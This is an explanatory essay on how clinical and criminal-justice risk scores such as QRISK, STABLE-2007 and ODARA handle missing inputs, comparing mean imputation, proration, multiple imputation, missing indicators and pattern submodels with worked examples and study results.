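When an input is missing, the data needed to calculate the range of possible scores usually exist. For a woman with no cholesterol result, other patients' records show how much cholesterol varies, and the formula shows how much it affects the score. The range due to factors that no tool asks about can't be calculated.

### The case for an averaged risk

A defender of filled-in scores can reply that an averaged risk is a good probability. If the model is right, 8.8% of people with this woman's known inputs will develop the disease, and no other single number is a better forecast until someone learns more about her. Josse and colleagues prove a version of this for a tool that uses the correct formula for complete records and the correct distribution of the missing values among people with the same known inputs. If values are missing at random, averaging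 the formula's result over that distribution gives the prediction with the smallest average squared error.

A score calculated from complete inputs is no truer than a filled-in one, because it is also an average over diet, genes and everything else the tool leaves out. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid argues that a risk always depends on the information used to estimate it. Suppose a good forecaster with limited data gives a 40% chance of rain on many different days. A good forecaster with more data will give a higher figure on some of those days and a lower one on others, but over many such days these figures will also average 40%.

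Even a complete-input score depends on choices that its readers never see. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the algorithm, the hospital that supplied the data, the definitions of some inputs and the handling of missing values. They then applied every model to the same 100 patients. Even with 10,000 patients in each training set, the middle 95% of the estimates for a given patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, although the models ranked patients about equally well. Since a complete-input score is itself so uncertain, falling short of one seems a poor reason to reject an averaged risk.

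The defence also applies to treatment decisions. Suppose a drug's benefit is proportional to the patient's risk, its harm is the same for everyone, and the doctor must decide today. The expected benefit then depends only on the average risk, so two patients at 8.8% should get the same treatment, even if one has a complete record and the other is missing an input.

This is a strong argument, but it doesn't cover most of the tools that fill in blanks. It applies only when the score is the average risk among people who share all the known inputs. Mean imputation instead calculates the risk at the average input, and QRISK3 bases its substitutes on only a few of the known inputs. Adding up the answered items on a form involves no averaging at all. The argument also fails if the reason for the blank is related to the risk in a way that the known inputs don't explain.

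Imrey and Dawid consider it rational to apply a group's figure to a new member "for whom no further relevant information is known". But doctors and judges often know more. Suppose the doctor sees fatty deposits around the woman's eyes that suggest high cholesterol. The deposits may add little if the calculator has her cholesterol result, but if it used an average, they are a good reason to think her risk is higher than the score. The doctor can't tell which applies without knowing whether the cholesterol input was blank. So even a correctly averaged risk is hard to combine with other evidence unless the reader knows what went into it.

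A well-calibrated score can still leave out information that distinguishes one patient from another. Dawid describes a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every day, and another correctly predicts each day whether it will rain. Both are calibrated, because it rains on half the days when the first one says 50%, and the second is never wrong. A tool that ignored every input and gave each patient the population's rate of disease would also be well calibrated, but almost useless for deciding whom to treat.

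The averaged risk omits what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the weight of an argument, which is the amount of relevant evidence behind its conclusion. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 *Treatise on Probability*, he distinguishes this from the conclusion's probability. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but either way it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Keynes admitted that he was unsure how important weight was.

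The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the idea with two coins. You know the first is fair and have watched it land heads on about half of a hundred tosses. You know nothing about the second. You might put the chance of heads at a half for both, but you have far more evidence for the first coin. Some philosophers conclude that a single number can't represent both states of belief, and would use a range of probabilities for the second coin. Others reply that the difference lies in how the probability responds to new evidence. One more head should change your estimate for the second coin but hardly affect your estimate for the first.

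The second reply applies well to risk scores. A score of 8.8% calculated without a cholesterol result could become 5% or 12.5% when the result arrives, whereas a score of 8.8% from a complete record has no missing result to change it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this difference doesn't by itself justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin. By the same reasoning, a doctor who must decide now has no reason to treat the two patients differently, but the difference matters if the doctor can order a blood test first.

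### How many people end up on the other side of the threshold

In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) used the general practice records of about 3.9 million patients in England to build a series of heart-risk models. Model A had the same inputs as QRISK2. Each later model added to the one before: Model B added the extra inputs of QRISK3, Model C added several other conditions and counts of recent medical records and prescriptions, Model D added the calendar year, and Model E added the patient's region.

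The team then scored 200,000 women and 200,000 men whose records they had not used to build the models. For models A to E, they imitated the working calculator by replacing any missing value for body mass index, cholesterol ratio, blood pressure or blood pressure variability with the average for the patient's age, sex and ethnicity. Model F uses the same formula as model E, but the team filled each gap with one random draw from the values plausible for that patient. Comparing E with F therefore isolates the effect of mean imputation.

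The table shows how many people changed sides of the 10% threshold for statin treatment, compared with their score under model A.

| Group under model A | Crossed with E | Crossed with F |
|---|---|---|
| 158,036 men below 10% | 1,953 | 2,850 |
| 41,964 men at 10% or more | 4,744 | 5,563 |
| 169,491 women below 10% | 1,649 | 1,978 |
| 30,509 women at 10% or more | 3,645 | 3,953 |

With F rather than E, 897 more of the men below the threshold crossed it, and 819 more of the men above it dropped below. So the choice between an average and a random draw put at least 1,716 men, or 0.9% of the total, on a different side of the threshold. For women, the minimum is 637, or 0.3%. The true numbers are probably higher, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out in these counts. For example, 1,146 men with a score of 9–10% under model A crossed the threshold with E, and 1,146 did with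 F, but these may not all be the same men.

The effect is easier to see further from the threshold. Of the men who scored 5–6% under model A, 30 crossed the 10% threshold under model E and 126 under model F. Filling gaps with averages rarely raises such a man's score above 10%, but a random draw sometimes gives him a high blood pressure or cholesterol ratio, as some of these men presumably have in reality. The change was larger for men, probably because their records had more gaps. Blood pressure was on record for 59% of men and 81% of women.

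For any one patient, a random draw is no better a guess than the average, and usually a worse one. Draws are useful for showing what happens across many patients, because they restore the variation among people with the same known inputs, which averages remove. The difference between E and F therefore estimates how many people would cross the cutoff if someone measured the missing inputs, but it doesn't show which people.

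The estimate also assumes that values are missing at random. If doctors mostly test the patients they are worried about, the untested ones are healthier than their imputed values suggest, and fewer of them would cross the threshold from below than estimated. On the other hand, the comparison seems to leave out smoking and ethnicity, which were also often missing. The team imputed both, but apparently used the same values for E and F. The effect of assuming that a patient with no smoking record is a non-smoker would therefore add to the estimate.

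Mean imputation explains little of the paper's best-known result. Among women with a risk of 9–10% under model A, the middle 95% of scores ran from 4.6% to 15.5% under model E, with averages in the blanks, and from 4.4% to 16.3% under model F. For men, the range widened from 5.1–13.7% under model E to 4.6–15.8% under model F. The biggest change came earlier in the series, when the team added the calendar year to account for heart disease falling by about 4% a year. The same trend accounts for most of their estimate that 3.8 million people in England could drop below the threshold for statins.

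The usual measures of accuracy barely changed from E to F. The c-index stayed at 0.87 for women and rose from 0.84 to 0.85 for men. The example of the woman with no cholesterol result helps explain why. Whether she develops heart disease depends mostly on chance and on causes that no input captures. For people with her known inputs, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is 0.088 × (1 − 0.088), or about 0.080, and differences in their complete-input risks contribute only about 0.0017 of that, or 2%. A missing input can therefore have a 31% chance of changing her treatment and still make almost no difference to how well the tool predicts outcomes.

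Later research has not settled how large the effect is for QRISK3. NICE has recommended QRISK3 since 2023, but *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease* notes that practices might need to keep using QRISK2 until their computer systems were updated. Studies that fill in missing values the way QRISK3 does, such as *Determining cardiovascular risk in patients with unattributed chest pain* and the work of Wambua and colleagues on women after pregnancy, test how well the scores perform across a population, not how much each patient's score would change. The effect could well be larger than for QRISK2, since QRISK3 also uses blood pressure variability, which Pate and colleagues found recorded for only half of the women and a fifth of the men.

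## Do filled-in scores still predict reoffending?

In two studies, Perley-Robertson and colleagues took risk assessments that were nearly complete, deleted answers at random, and checked whether the new totals still ranked men who reoffended above men who did not. The totals did so about as well as before, even with half the answers gone, which the researchers had not expected. The result is useful, but much of it follows from how they deleted the answers.

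### Half the answers deleted

The 2024 study used the records of men under community supervision in British Columbia. Officers had rated 4,286 of them on the STABLE-2007, the 13-item tool for sexual reoffending, and had also rated 455 of those men on the SARA-V2, the 20-item tool for partner violence. Over an average of four and a half years, 200 of the 4,286 men (4.7%) were charged with a new sexual offence. Of the 455, 139 (30.5%) were charged with a new domestic violence offence.

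The team made five versions of each dataset with items deleted. In the mildest version, nearly every form lost between 1% and 10% of its items. In the most severe, nearly every form lost between 41% and 50%, which for most men meant six of the 13 items on the STABLE-2007. The team then calculated each man's total three times, by summing the remaining items, by proration and by multiple imputation. They left reoffending out of the imputation because no assessor could know about it in advance.

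The table shows the STABLE-2007 results. Its last column is for the richer of two imputation models, the one that also used information from outside the form, such as criminal history.

| Items deleted per man | Average total, summed | Average total, prorated | c-index, summed | c-index, prorated | c-index, imputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.47 | 7.50 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| 1–10% | 6.87 | 7.47 | 0.669 | 0.668 | 0.671 |
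| 11–20% | 6.27 | 7.45 | 0.666 | 0.665 | 0.670 |
| 21–30% | 5.37 | 7.38 | 0.672 | 0.670 | 0.667 |
| 31–40% | 4.46 | 7.35 | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.663 |
| 41–50% | 3.82 | 7.15 | 0.653 | 0.652 | 0.662 |

Summing roughly halved the average total, while proration lowered it by about a third of a point. The c-index fell by less than 0.02 with every method, well within the margin of error (with no deletions, the 95% confidence interval was 0.63 to 0.71). The SARA-V2 results were similar. The average total fell from 16.3 to 8.6 with summing and hardly changed with proration, while the c-index stayed between 0.58 and 0.60.

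Perley-Robertson and colleagues had predicted that summing and proration would become less accurate as more items were missing, and that multiple imputation would outperform them. One explanation they offer for the different result is that both tools have more items than they need. Risk factors tend to occur together, so the remaining items carry much of the information in the deleted ones.

### Why the ranking survives

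Another, simpler explanation is that if every form is missing about the same share of its items, adding up the rest lowers everyone's total by about the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change.

The order does change somewhat, because chance decides which items each man loses. Suppose a form has n items, m of them remain, and s² is the variance of one man's own ratings. His prorated total then varies around his complete total with a variance of

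n² × (1/m − 1/n) × s²

The ratings reported for the SARA-V2 imply an average s² of about 0.67. With roughly half of the 20 items left, the formula gives a variance of about 12.5, or a standard deviation of about 3.5. A man's prorated total therefore typically differs from his complete total by three or four points on a 40-point scale.

This explains why the standard deviation of the prorated SARA-V2 totals grew from 6.84 to 7.83 while the average stayed almost the same. The original spread came from real differences between the men, and chance in which items remained added more. Adding the two variances gives 6.84² + 12.5, or about 59.3, which is a standard deviation of 7.7, close to the observed 7.83. When the remaining items were summed without prorating, the standard deviation fell to 4.09 because the totals were smaller.

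Such errors are large for one man but hardly affect the c-index, because these tools separate reoffenders from other men only moderately well even without them. On the STABLE-2007, the same formula gives a typical error of about two points, while complete totals have a standard deviation of 4.8. If totals follow a bell curve, errors of that size should lower the c-index from 0.669 to about 0.656. The observed figure was 0.652.

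### When a total becomes a band or a rate

Officers use the STABLE-2007 to place men in risk bands rather than to rank them against each other. A total of 0 to 3 is low, 4 to 11 is moderate and 12 or more is high. The average score in British Columbia was in the middle of the moderate band when forms were complete. When nearly half the items were deleted and the rest summed, the average fell to 3.8, just below the moderate band. A man whose score drops this way might be supervised differently even though nothing about him has changed.

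The band can then be combined with the result of the Static-99R, which is based on a man's age, history and victims, to give one of five overall risk levels and an estimated reoffending rate. Under that system, a point lost to a blank matters only if it moves him into a lower band. ATSA's *Obtaining more precise risk estimates from static 99r stable 2007 combinations* describes a newer method that uses logistic regression to combine the two scores rather than the two categories. This makes the estimates more precise, but any point lost to a blank then lowers the estimated rate.

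The effect on the ODARA, the police tool for partner violence, is just as large. In its 2025 study, the team deleted 41–50% of each man's items, and the average summed total fell from 8.6 to 4.6. These high-risk men then scored lower on average than the defendant in New Jersey's sample report, who scored 5, so they would get a lower published reoffending rate than he did.

Proration avoids this fall, but it doesn't guarantee that the published rates still apply. A very high prorated total is often high partly because the items that could be scored happened to be the man's worst ones. As a rough estimate from the two SARA-V2 standard deviations, 6.84² divided by 7.83² is 0.76, so a man whose prorated total is 10 points above average would, on average, be only about 7.6 points above it with a complete form. Low prorated totals are too low for the same reason. A table of reoffending rates based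 on complete forms would therefore overstate the risk of men with high prorated totals and understate it for men with low ones. Multiple imputation did not widen the spread in this way.

Neither study tested whether filled-in totals are well calibrated. The British Columbia assessments came from a field study of 4,433 men that examined calibration as well as discrimination, according to Palo Alto University's *But does it actually work*. However, almost all of those forms were complete. Perley-Robertson and colleagues did not repeat the calibration check after deleting items, and they list it as future work.

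### Blanks for some men but not for others

In practice, some forms have missing items and others are complete. Perley-Robertson and colleagues give the example of a man who will reoffend and whose true STABLE-2007 score is 20, but who scores 10 because items are missing. Another man, who won't reoffend, has a complete form and also scores 10. Summing the items makes the two men look equally risky. A test that removes a similar share of items from every form will mostly miss this problem.

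In their 2025 study, Perley-Robertson and colleagues therefore varied how many men had items deleted. They applied the same five levels of deletion to a random third of the 267 men from the specialist Canadian police unit, to two-thirds, and to all of them. Over an average of 2.4 years, 99 of the 267 men (37%) had a new charge or conviction for violence against a partner. The table shows the ODARA results at the highest level of deletion, 41–50% of items.

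| Men with items deleted | Average total, summed | c-index, summed | Average total, prorated | c-index, prorated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 0.55 | 8.7 | 0.56 |
| One-third | 7.3 | 0.54 | 8.8 | 0.58 |
| Two-thirds | 6.0 | 0.55 | 8.7 | 0.55 |
| All | 4.6 | 0.52 | 8.6 | 0.53 |

The average summed total fell by 15%, 30% and 46.5% as the researchers deleted data for more men. They expected the c-index for the summed totals to fall when only some men had missing data, but it barely changed. The SARA-V2 results were similar.

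This is limited evidence that the tools can cope with gaps, because the ODARA had almost no accuracy to lose in this sample. With no deletions, the summed ODARA had a c-index of 0.55 (confidence interval 0.496 to 0.611). That interval includes 0.5, the value expected from random ranking, so the ODARA may have ranked these men no better than chance.

A rough calculation shows how much damage the test could have missed. When a third of the men lost nearly half their items, their summed totals dropped by about four points, almost twice the standard deviation of complete totals. Nearly all of them therefore ended up below nearly all of the men with complete forms. Suppose this happened without exception. If two men are drawn at random, the chance that one has gaps and the other doesn't is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. In those pairs the ranking depends only on who has gaps, which is unrelated to reoffending,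 so it is right half the time. In the other 5/9 of pairs, suppose the tool still works as well as it did with complete forms. If c is its original c-index, the new one is

5/9 × c + 4/9 × 0.5

For a tool that starts at 0.55, the formula gives 0.53, a drop too small to detect with 267 men. The ODARA usually does better: Perley-Robertson and colleagues cite a figure of 0.69 from pooled studies. Starting from 0.69, the formula gives 0.61, which would be a serious loss. So in a more typical group of men, summing incomplete forms alongside complete ones could make the ranking much worse, and this study could not have shown it.

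The same reasoning is the best argument for proration, stronger than the c-indexes. Proration puts men with gaps back on the same scale as everyone else, so they don't rank at the bottom merely because an officer left items blank.

Perley-Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that both tools performed poorly in this group. They think this is because the men were all high-risk, which made them hard to tell apart. They also wanted to compare the effect of losing strong predictors with that of losing weak ones, but the total scores predicted so poorly that an analysis of individual items would probably have shown nothing.

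The team's way of comparing the methods also makes it easy to find "no difference". They counted one method as meaningfully better only if its c-index fell in a higher category of effect size and the confidence intervals did not overlap. But all the methods scored the same men, so their errors are largely correlated, and two intervals can overlap widely even when one method is consistently a little better. In the STABLE-2007 table, for example, the c-index for the richer imputation model is 0.01 higher than for proration at the two highest levels of deletion. We can't tell from overlapping intervals whether that difference is due to chance.

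### What a stable average can hide

Both studies conclude that proration is defensible, partly because the average total hardly changed. This kind of deletion made that result almost certain. If every item on a man's form is equally likely to be deleted, the average of all his possible prorated totals is exactly his complete total, however much his items differ.

An invented man has a STABLE-2007 total of 14, which puts him in the high band. Five of his items are rated 2, four are rated 1 and four are rated 0. Six of these 13 items can be deleted in 1,716 ways. His prorated total averages 14 across all of them, but individual totals range from 5.6 to 22.3, and about a quarter put him in the moderate band. Adding up the seven remaining ratings without prorating does far worse, since he stays in the high band in only six of the 1,716 cases.

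Across a whole caseload, men who rise a band offset men like him who drop one, and the average doesn't show either change. Neither study reports how many men changed band.

The average would also have changed if some items had been more likely to go missing than others. Most STABLE-2007 items in British Columbia had an average rating between 0.2 and 0.8, but one averaged 1.2. If that item were always the missing one, proration would fill it with the average of the rest, between 0.5 and 0.6, which would understate the typical man's total by more than half a point. Perley-Robertson and colleagues correctly report that differences between item averages caused no bias in their 2025 results, but this is because items were deleted at random, which cancelled the differences out.

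Earlier research on questionnaires is more encouraging about small gaps. Perley-Robertson and colleagues cite a simulation by Downey and King in which prorated and original scores correlated at 0.99 when up to a fifth of people lacked 10–40% of their items at random. The correlation fell to 0.93 when up to 35% of people had gaps, some as large as 70% of the items. But each questionnaire measured a single trait, so one answer was a good guide to another. Risk tools mix different kinds of item, such as criminal history and hostility, so proration probably works less well for them.

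The researchers write that the 2024 results have "stronger implications for research than for practice", and that nobody should rely on a STABLE-2007 or SARA-V2 result based on half the items. Their main advice is to other researchers, who often discard incomplete cases and, in their view, don't need to. For individual assessments, they recommend following the tool's manual, and prorating where it gives no rule. In the 2025 study they prorated for up to eight missing ODARA items, but they tell assessors to keep to the official limit of five.

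That advice seems right for a form with one or two gaps. If an officer has to report a total, a prorated one is better than a sum that treats every missing item as favorable. The studies don't show that a total with five of its 13 items filled in is good enough to decide how one man is supervised.

### Blanks that follow a pattern

Real gaps are rarely random, but neither study deleted items systematically. The SARA-V2 forms from British Columbia did have some natural gaps, which the team found were not completely random. All the methods still performed similarly on these forms, but only 2.1% of the items were blank, too few to test the methods well.

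The closest thing to a test of a specific gap concerns the VRAG-R, a tool for predicting violence. Its antisociality item requires training to score and is often unavailable from files. According to Palo Alto University's *Keep out of trouble*, the tool's AUC was 0.75 when its developers removed the item for everyone, about the same as the full version's 0.75 to 0.76. So a tool can predict about as well without one particular item. But everyone was still scored on the same items, which is easier to handle than an item missing for only some people.

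Storey and Strand (2016), in *The Influence of Victim Vulnerability and Gender on Police Officers' Assessment*, examined 867 Swedish police cases scored on the B-SAFER, a shorter relative of the SARA. Officers left out the items on the victim's vulnerability more often when a woman had assaulted a man than when a man had assaulted a woman. This could bias comparisons between the two groups, but the study did not test how the omissions affected accuracy.

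Computer scientists have gone further with records from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023) deleted values in several ways, including one in which the chance of a blank depended on the outcome the model was meant to predict. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) made some of the blanks depend on a sensitive characteristic of the defendant, and the variables with blanks included age and COMPAS's own risk category. Both papers are about the fairness of predictive models, and neither tests a fixed form whose total an officer prorates.

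Studies of naturally incomplete assessments have given mixed results. Perley-Robertson and colleagues mention one in which four tools predicted better after the researchers dropped incomplete cases. This appears to be *A Multisite Comparison of Actuarial Risk Instruments for Sex Offenders* (Harris, Rice and colleagues, 2003), which covered 396 men. Perley-Robertson and colleagues also mention a meta-analysis that found better accuracy in studies with more missing data. Both findings are hard to interpret because incomplete cases may differ from complete ones in other ways.

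One such difference is how carefully the officer did the assessment. Hanson, Helmus and Harris (2015), in *Assessing the Risk and Needs of Supervised Sexual Offenders*, followed 768 men for an average of seven years after 139 Canadian supervision officers had assessed them. The STABLE-2007 improved on predictions from the men's histories alone, but only for complete cases. The researchers took this as a sign that some officers are better than others at judging things like hostility or impulsiveness. In an earlier report, *Assessing the risk of sexual offenders on community supervision*, Hanson, Harris and colleagues (2007) also found higher AUCs for ratings by officers who sent in the requested information on time (0.77 to 0.80) than for the ratings of all officers (0.76).

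If that interpretation is right, a blank can indicate that the other answers on the form are less reliable. An officer who skipped four items may have hurried through the other nine. Deleting answers at random from carefully completed forms can't reproduce this problem, because the remaining answers are unaffected. On a hurried form, proration fills the gaps with the average of ratings that may be wrong.

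## Which way of handling a blank works best in statistical and machine-learning models?

An officer scoring a paper form can do little more than add up the answered items or scale up their total. The developers of a statistical model can also estimate a missing value from the rest of the record, or design the model to expect blanks. No method has performed best in every comparison. The choice of method seems to matter less than whether the tool handles blanks in everyday use the same way it did when its developers built and tested it. Among methods that meet this condition, the differences in accuracy are often small.

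### Scoring one patient in six ways

An invented formula predicts a patient's risk from blood pressure (B) and cholesterol (C), both measured in standard deviations above or below average. The sum is

s = −2.5 + 0.5B + 0.5C

and the risk is 1/(1 + e^−s). The two inputs have a correlation of 0.4, so people whose blood pressure is one standard deviation above average have cholesterol 0.4 standard deviations above average, on average. Jonas has very high blood pressure (B = 2) and no cholesterol result.

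**Mean imputation** enters the average, C = 0. His sum is −1.5 and his risk is 18%.

**Regression imputation** estimates his cholesterol from his other inputs, using an equation that the developers saved. Here the estimate is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, which gives a sum of −1.1 and a risk of 25%. Mi and colleagues create such an equation by fitting a regression to the patients who have a value for the input, predicting it from the inputs that nobody is missing. If the input is a yes-or-no answer, their code rounds the estimate to the nearer answer. The Utrecht calculator for sickness after surgery entered 0.4 for a 40% chance of abdominal surgery. Rounding would turn that into a "no" and lose the 40% probability.

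A patient may also lack inputs that the equation needs. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *missForestPredict*, describe software that handles this. It first puts an average in every blank. It then replaces each average, in a fixed order, with an estimate from a saved random forest that uses all the other inputs, and repeats this round as many times as it did in development.

**Multiple imputation** fills a blank with several plausible values instead of one. Five draws for Jonas might be −0.4, 0.3, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.1, which give risks of 15%, 21%, 25%, 29% and 39%. Their average is 26%, slightly above the 25% from regression imputation because the risk curve bends upwards. The draws are hard to produce in a clinic because they generally require rerunning the imputation on the original data, as Mercaldo and Blume pointed out. Since 2020 the popular software package mice has been able to fill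 blanks for a patient who was not in the original data, but it refits its models every time it runs. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, judged that too slow for real-time use. Privacy rules may also keep the original data out of the clinic.

**A missing indicator** is an extra input, M, that equals 1 if cholesterol is blank and 0 otherwise. The developers fill the blanks with a fixed value, add M and estimate all the weights again. Suppose that untested patients in their records fell ill more often than their other inputs would suggest. The new formula might be

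s = −2.5 + 0.6B + 0.5C + 0.3M

With C = 0 and M = 1, Jonas's sum is −1.0 and his risk is 27%.

**A pattern submodel** for patients without a cholesterol result leaves C out altogether. In the same records it might be

s = −2.2 + 0.7B

which gives Jonas a sum of −0.8 and a risk of 31%. Blood pressure has a weight of 0.7 because it now does two jobs. It contributes its own 0.5, plus 0.5 × 0.4 for what it reveals about cholesterol. The indicator formula has to serve patients with and without a result, so its weight of 0.6 is a compromise. Mercaldo and Blume show that the two approaches become the same if the developers fill the blanks by regression imputation and let every weight change with the indicator.

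A tree model can handle a blank without filling it in. For example, a tree might split patients by whether their cholesterol is above average. In training, the algorithm tries putting the untested patients on each side of the split and keeps whichever option predicts better. Jonas, who has no cholesterol result, then goes to that side. Josse and colleagues recommend a version called "missing incorporated in attribute", which can also split patients by whether the value is missing. Neither version can learn where to send a blank if that input was never missing in the training data.

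| Method | Jonas's risk | What the tool needs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 18% | The average for each input |
| Regression imputation | 25% | An equation for each input that may be blank |
| Multiple imputation | 26% | Usually the development data, and software to rerun the imputation |
| Missing indicator | 27% | A formula whose developers included the indicator |
| Pattern submodel | 31% | A formula for each combination of available inputs |
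| Tree that accepts blanks | Depends on the tree | Only the trained trees |

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, also accept blanks. They are neural networks trained in advance on a very large number of artificial tables. A user supplies a table of past patients with known outcomes and a row for the new patient, and the network predicts the new patient's outcome without further training. It normally needs the past patients' data each time it is used, so it can raise the same privacy problem as multiple imputation. None of the four comparisons described below tested such a model.

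Pattern submodels are more practical than they first look, because most combinations of present and absent inputs never occur. Ten inputs allow 1,024 combinations, but Mercaldo and Blume found only 23 among 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients in an American study called SUPPORT. To fit the submodel for a combination with 22 patients or fewer, they used every patient who had the inputs present in that combination and ignored any other inputs recorded for those patients.

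Mercaldo and Blume argue for submodels, which use a separate model for each combination of missing inputs. A tool's expected error is the average error for each combination, multiplied by that combination's share of patients and summed. Minimizing the error within each combination therefore minimizes the total, whatever the reason for the blanks. This argument doesn't apply to the c-index, which compares patients across combinations, and it assumes that each group has enough patients to estimate the model's weights well. On the real SUPPORT records, submodels did no better than multiple imputation. They did clearly better only after Mercaldo and Blume made a missing blood oxygen result highly informative by adding 25 points to the outcome, a severity score, for every patient without one.

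### How cholesterol nearly disappeared from QRISK

Medical researchers generally learn to use multiple imputation, and to include the outcome in the information used to predict the missing values. This is right for their purpose, though it can look like cheating. They want to know, for example, how strongly cholesterol is related to heart disease. If it is related, patients who later had a heart attack probably had higher cholesterol than similar patients who didn't, and the filled-in values should reflect that difference.

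Multiple imputation can go wrong, as it did in the first version of QRISK. In *Derivation and validation of QRISK, a new cardiovascular disease risk score*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2007) used the records of 1.28 million British patients and filled the gaps by multiple imputation. About 70% of the patients had no recorded cholesterol ratio. In the published formula, the hazard ratio for the cholesterol ratio was 1.001 for both men and women. A hazard ratio is the factor that multiplies the rate of disease when one input rises by one unit and the others stay the same. A man with a cholesterol ratio of 8 would therefore have a rate only 0.4% higher than a similar man with a ratio of 4, which contradicts decades of research.

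Within weeks, critics including the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed this out in letters to the *BMJ*, which had published the formula. The team reanalysed the patients with complete records and found hazard ratios of 1.20 for women and 1.25 for men. At 1.25, the man with a ratio of 8 has about 2.4 times the rate of the man with a ratio of 4. The team also revised the imputation and reported that the hazard ratios had risen to "more biologically plausible values", which went into the working calculator.

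One group of critics blamed the original result on leaving the outcome out of the imputation. The filled-in values then had no connection with who fell ill, beyond what the other inputs already explained, and diluted the real ones. This very likely explains part of the result, but a rough calculation suggests it doesn't explain all of it. If 30% of patients have real values and the rest have values unrelated to disease, the logarithm of the hazard ratio should shrink to about 30% of its true size. A true hazard ratio of 1.25 would become 1.07, and 1.20 would become 1.06. The estimate was 1.001, so something else probably lowered it further.

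In their reply, Hippisley-Cox and colleagues listed additions to the imputation, including new cases of diabetes and the number of prescriptions for aspirin and statins during the study, but did not mention the outcome. Doctors often prescribe both drugs after a heart attack, so the prescription counts may have supplied some of the missing information about who fell ill.

The team's test of the formula had not revealed the error. According to one of the letters, the test filled in every missing cholesterol ratio with the average for the patient's age and sex. Among patients who all have an average ratio, a formula that ignores cholesterol works about as well as one that uses it, so the test could not show how well the formula would work for a patient with a measured ratio.

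### Why a forecaster can't follow the same advice

A tool has to fill Jonas's blank before anyone knows whether he will have a heart attack. If the developers used the outcome to fill blanks, they built the model on more accurate guesses than the tool can make in practice.

Regression imputation should not use the outcome, even during model development. It fills each blank with a single best estimate and no random variation, so if that estimate is based partly on the outcome, the model is given information about the outcome it is meant to predict. An input with many blanks, such as cholesterol, then looks like a much stronger predictor than it is. The random variation in multiple imputation prevents this.

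In *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022), Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues used simulated patients to measure how much these choices matter. Each patient had two inputs with a correlation of 0.4, and one patient in ten had the outcome. One input was blank for 10% to 75% of patients. The blanks were random in some versions, and in others depended on the second input, the missing value or the outcome. The team created 10,000 patients at a time, built models on half and tested the models on the rest. They did this 200 times for each of 864 combinations of settings.

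When patients could have blanks in use, the tool's predictions were far better calibrated if the outcome was left out of the imputation during both development and use. Including it during development gave more accurate weights but worse predictions. When every patient would have complete data in use, multiple imputation with the outcome worked best, which is the standard advice. Regression imputation did about as well as multiple imputation when it left out the outcome, but did badly when it included the outcome, whatever the reason for the blanks.

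The study by Sisk and colleagues may exaggerate the harm from a mismatch under multiple imputation. They measured accuracy separately in each of 20 filled-in copies of the test data and averaged the results. They acknowledge that a working tool would more likely average each patient's 20 predicted risks into one. Doing so cancels much of the random variation between copies.

Missing indicators made little difference in most of these simulations. They helped somewhat when blanks depended on the missing value or on the outcome. But they made predictions worse when blanks in the development data depended on the outcome and the patients later scored had complete data, because the model relied on a pattern of blanks that was absent from the new data.

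### Matching all three stages

Tsvetanova and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, added the testing stage. They simulated 100,000 patients for building each model and another 100,000 for testing it, under 600 combinations of settings, and allowed the reasons for blanks to differ between the two groups. They then tried different combinations of methods for filling blanks in development, testing and use.

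For tools that accept blanks, the only rule that held throughout was to handle them the same way at all three stages. If a tool was going to fill blanks with averages, models built using any other method were poorly calibrated.

Jonas's formula shows how this happens. Suppose for simplicity that being untested is unrelated to a patient's health. The correct weight for blood pressure is then 0.5 for patients with complete records, but 0.7 for patients without a cholesterol result. With the average in the blank, the formula gives Jonas 18% when about 26% would be right. Someone whose blood pressure is two standard deviations below average gets 2.9% when about 2.2% would be right. So the predictions for untested patients are too close together. If the developers had also put averages in the blanks, the weight for blood pressure would have come out between 0.5 and 0.7. That would reduce the error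 for untested patients but introduce one for patients with complete records.

Part of the result on testing is true by definition. The team defined bias as the difference between a tool's accuracy in the test and its accuracy with the method planned for use, so a test that uses the same method has no bias. More informatively, they found that the bias depended mainly on how the testers filled blanks, and little on how the developers had built the model. A test of an existing tool should therefore fill blanks the way the tool does in practice. Wambua and colleagues did this when they tested QRISK3 on women after pregnancy. Collins and Altman filled some of the blanks in their test of QRISK2 by multiple imputation, so they measured the accuracy of a procedure that no surgery was using.

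The team repeated the exercise on real records of 6,600 lung surgery patients, 204 of whom died within 90 days. Tests based on regression imputation and multiple imputation gave similar estimates of accuracy, while those based on averages and pattern submodels gave noticeably different ones. The gaps in these records were fairly small because the registry had already removed every variable missing for more than 20% of patients.

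Tsvetanova and colleagues cite QRISK as an example of a mismatch between development and use, because its developers filled gaps using multiple imputation that included the outcome, while the working calculator fills them with averages. They write that ideally there would be one model for people with complete data and another for people without. Two doctors, McManus and Mant, had noticed the underlying problem in a 2007 letter about the first QRISK. They thought the score was excellent for searching a practice's records for people at high risk, where gaps are normal. But they did not think anyone had shown it to be better than older scores for a patient in the surgery with every measurement available.

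### Results from hospital records

Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, used data from real patients at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. In simulated data, researchers set the relationships between variables themselves. The team's model predicts each day whether a patient with a catheter in a large vein will develop a bloodstream infection from it within a week. The data covered 30,862 catheter periods, of which 970 (3.1%) led to an infection. The team split the admissions at random 100 times, building each model on two-thirds and testing it on the rest. In the main comparison, they filled the test patients' blanks without using those patients' outcomes.

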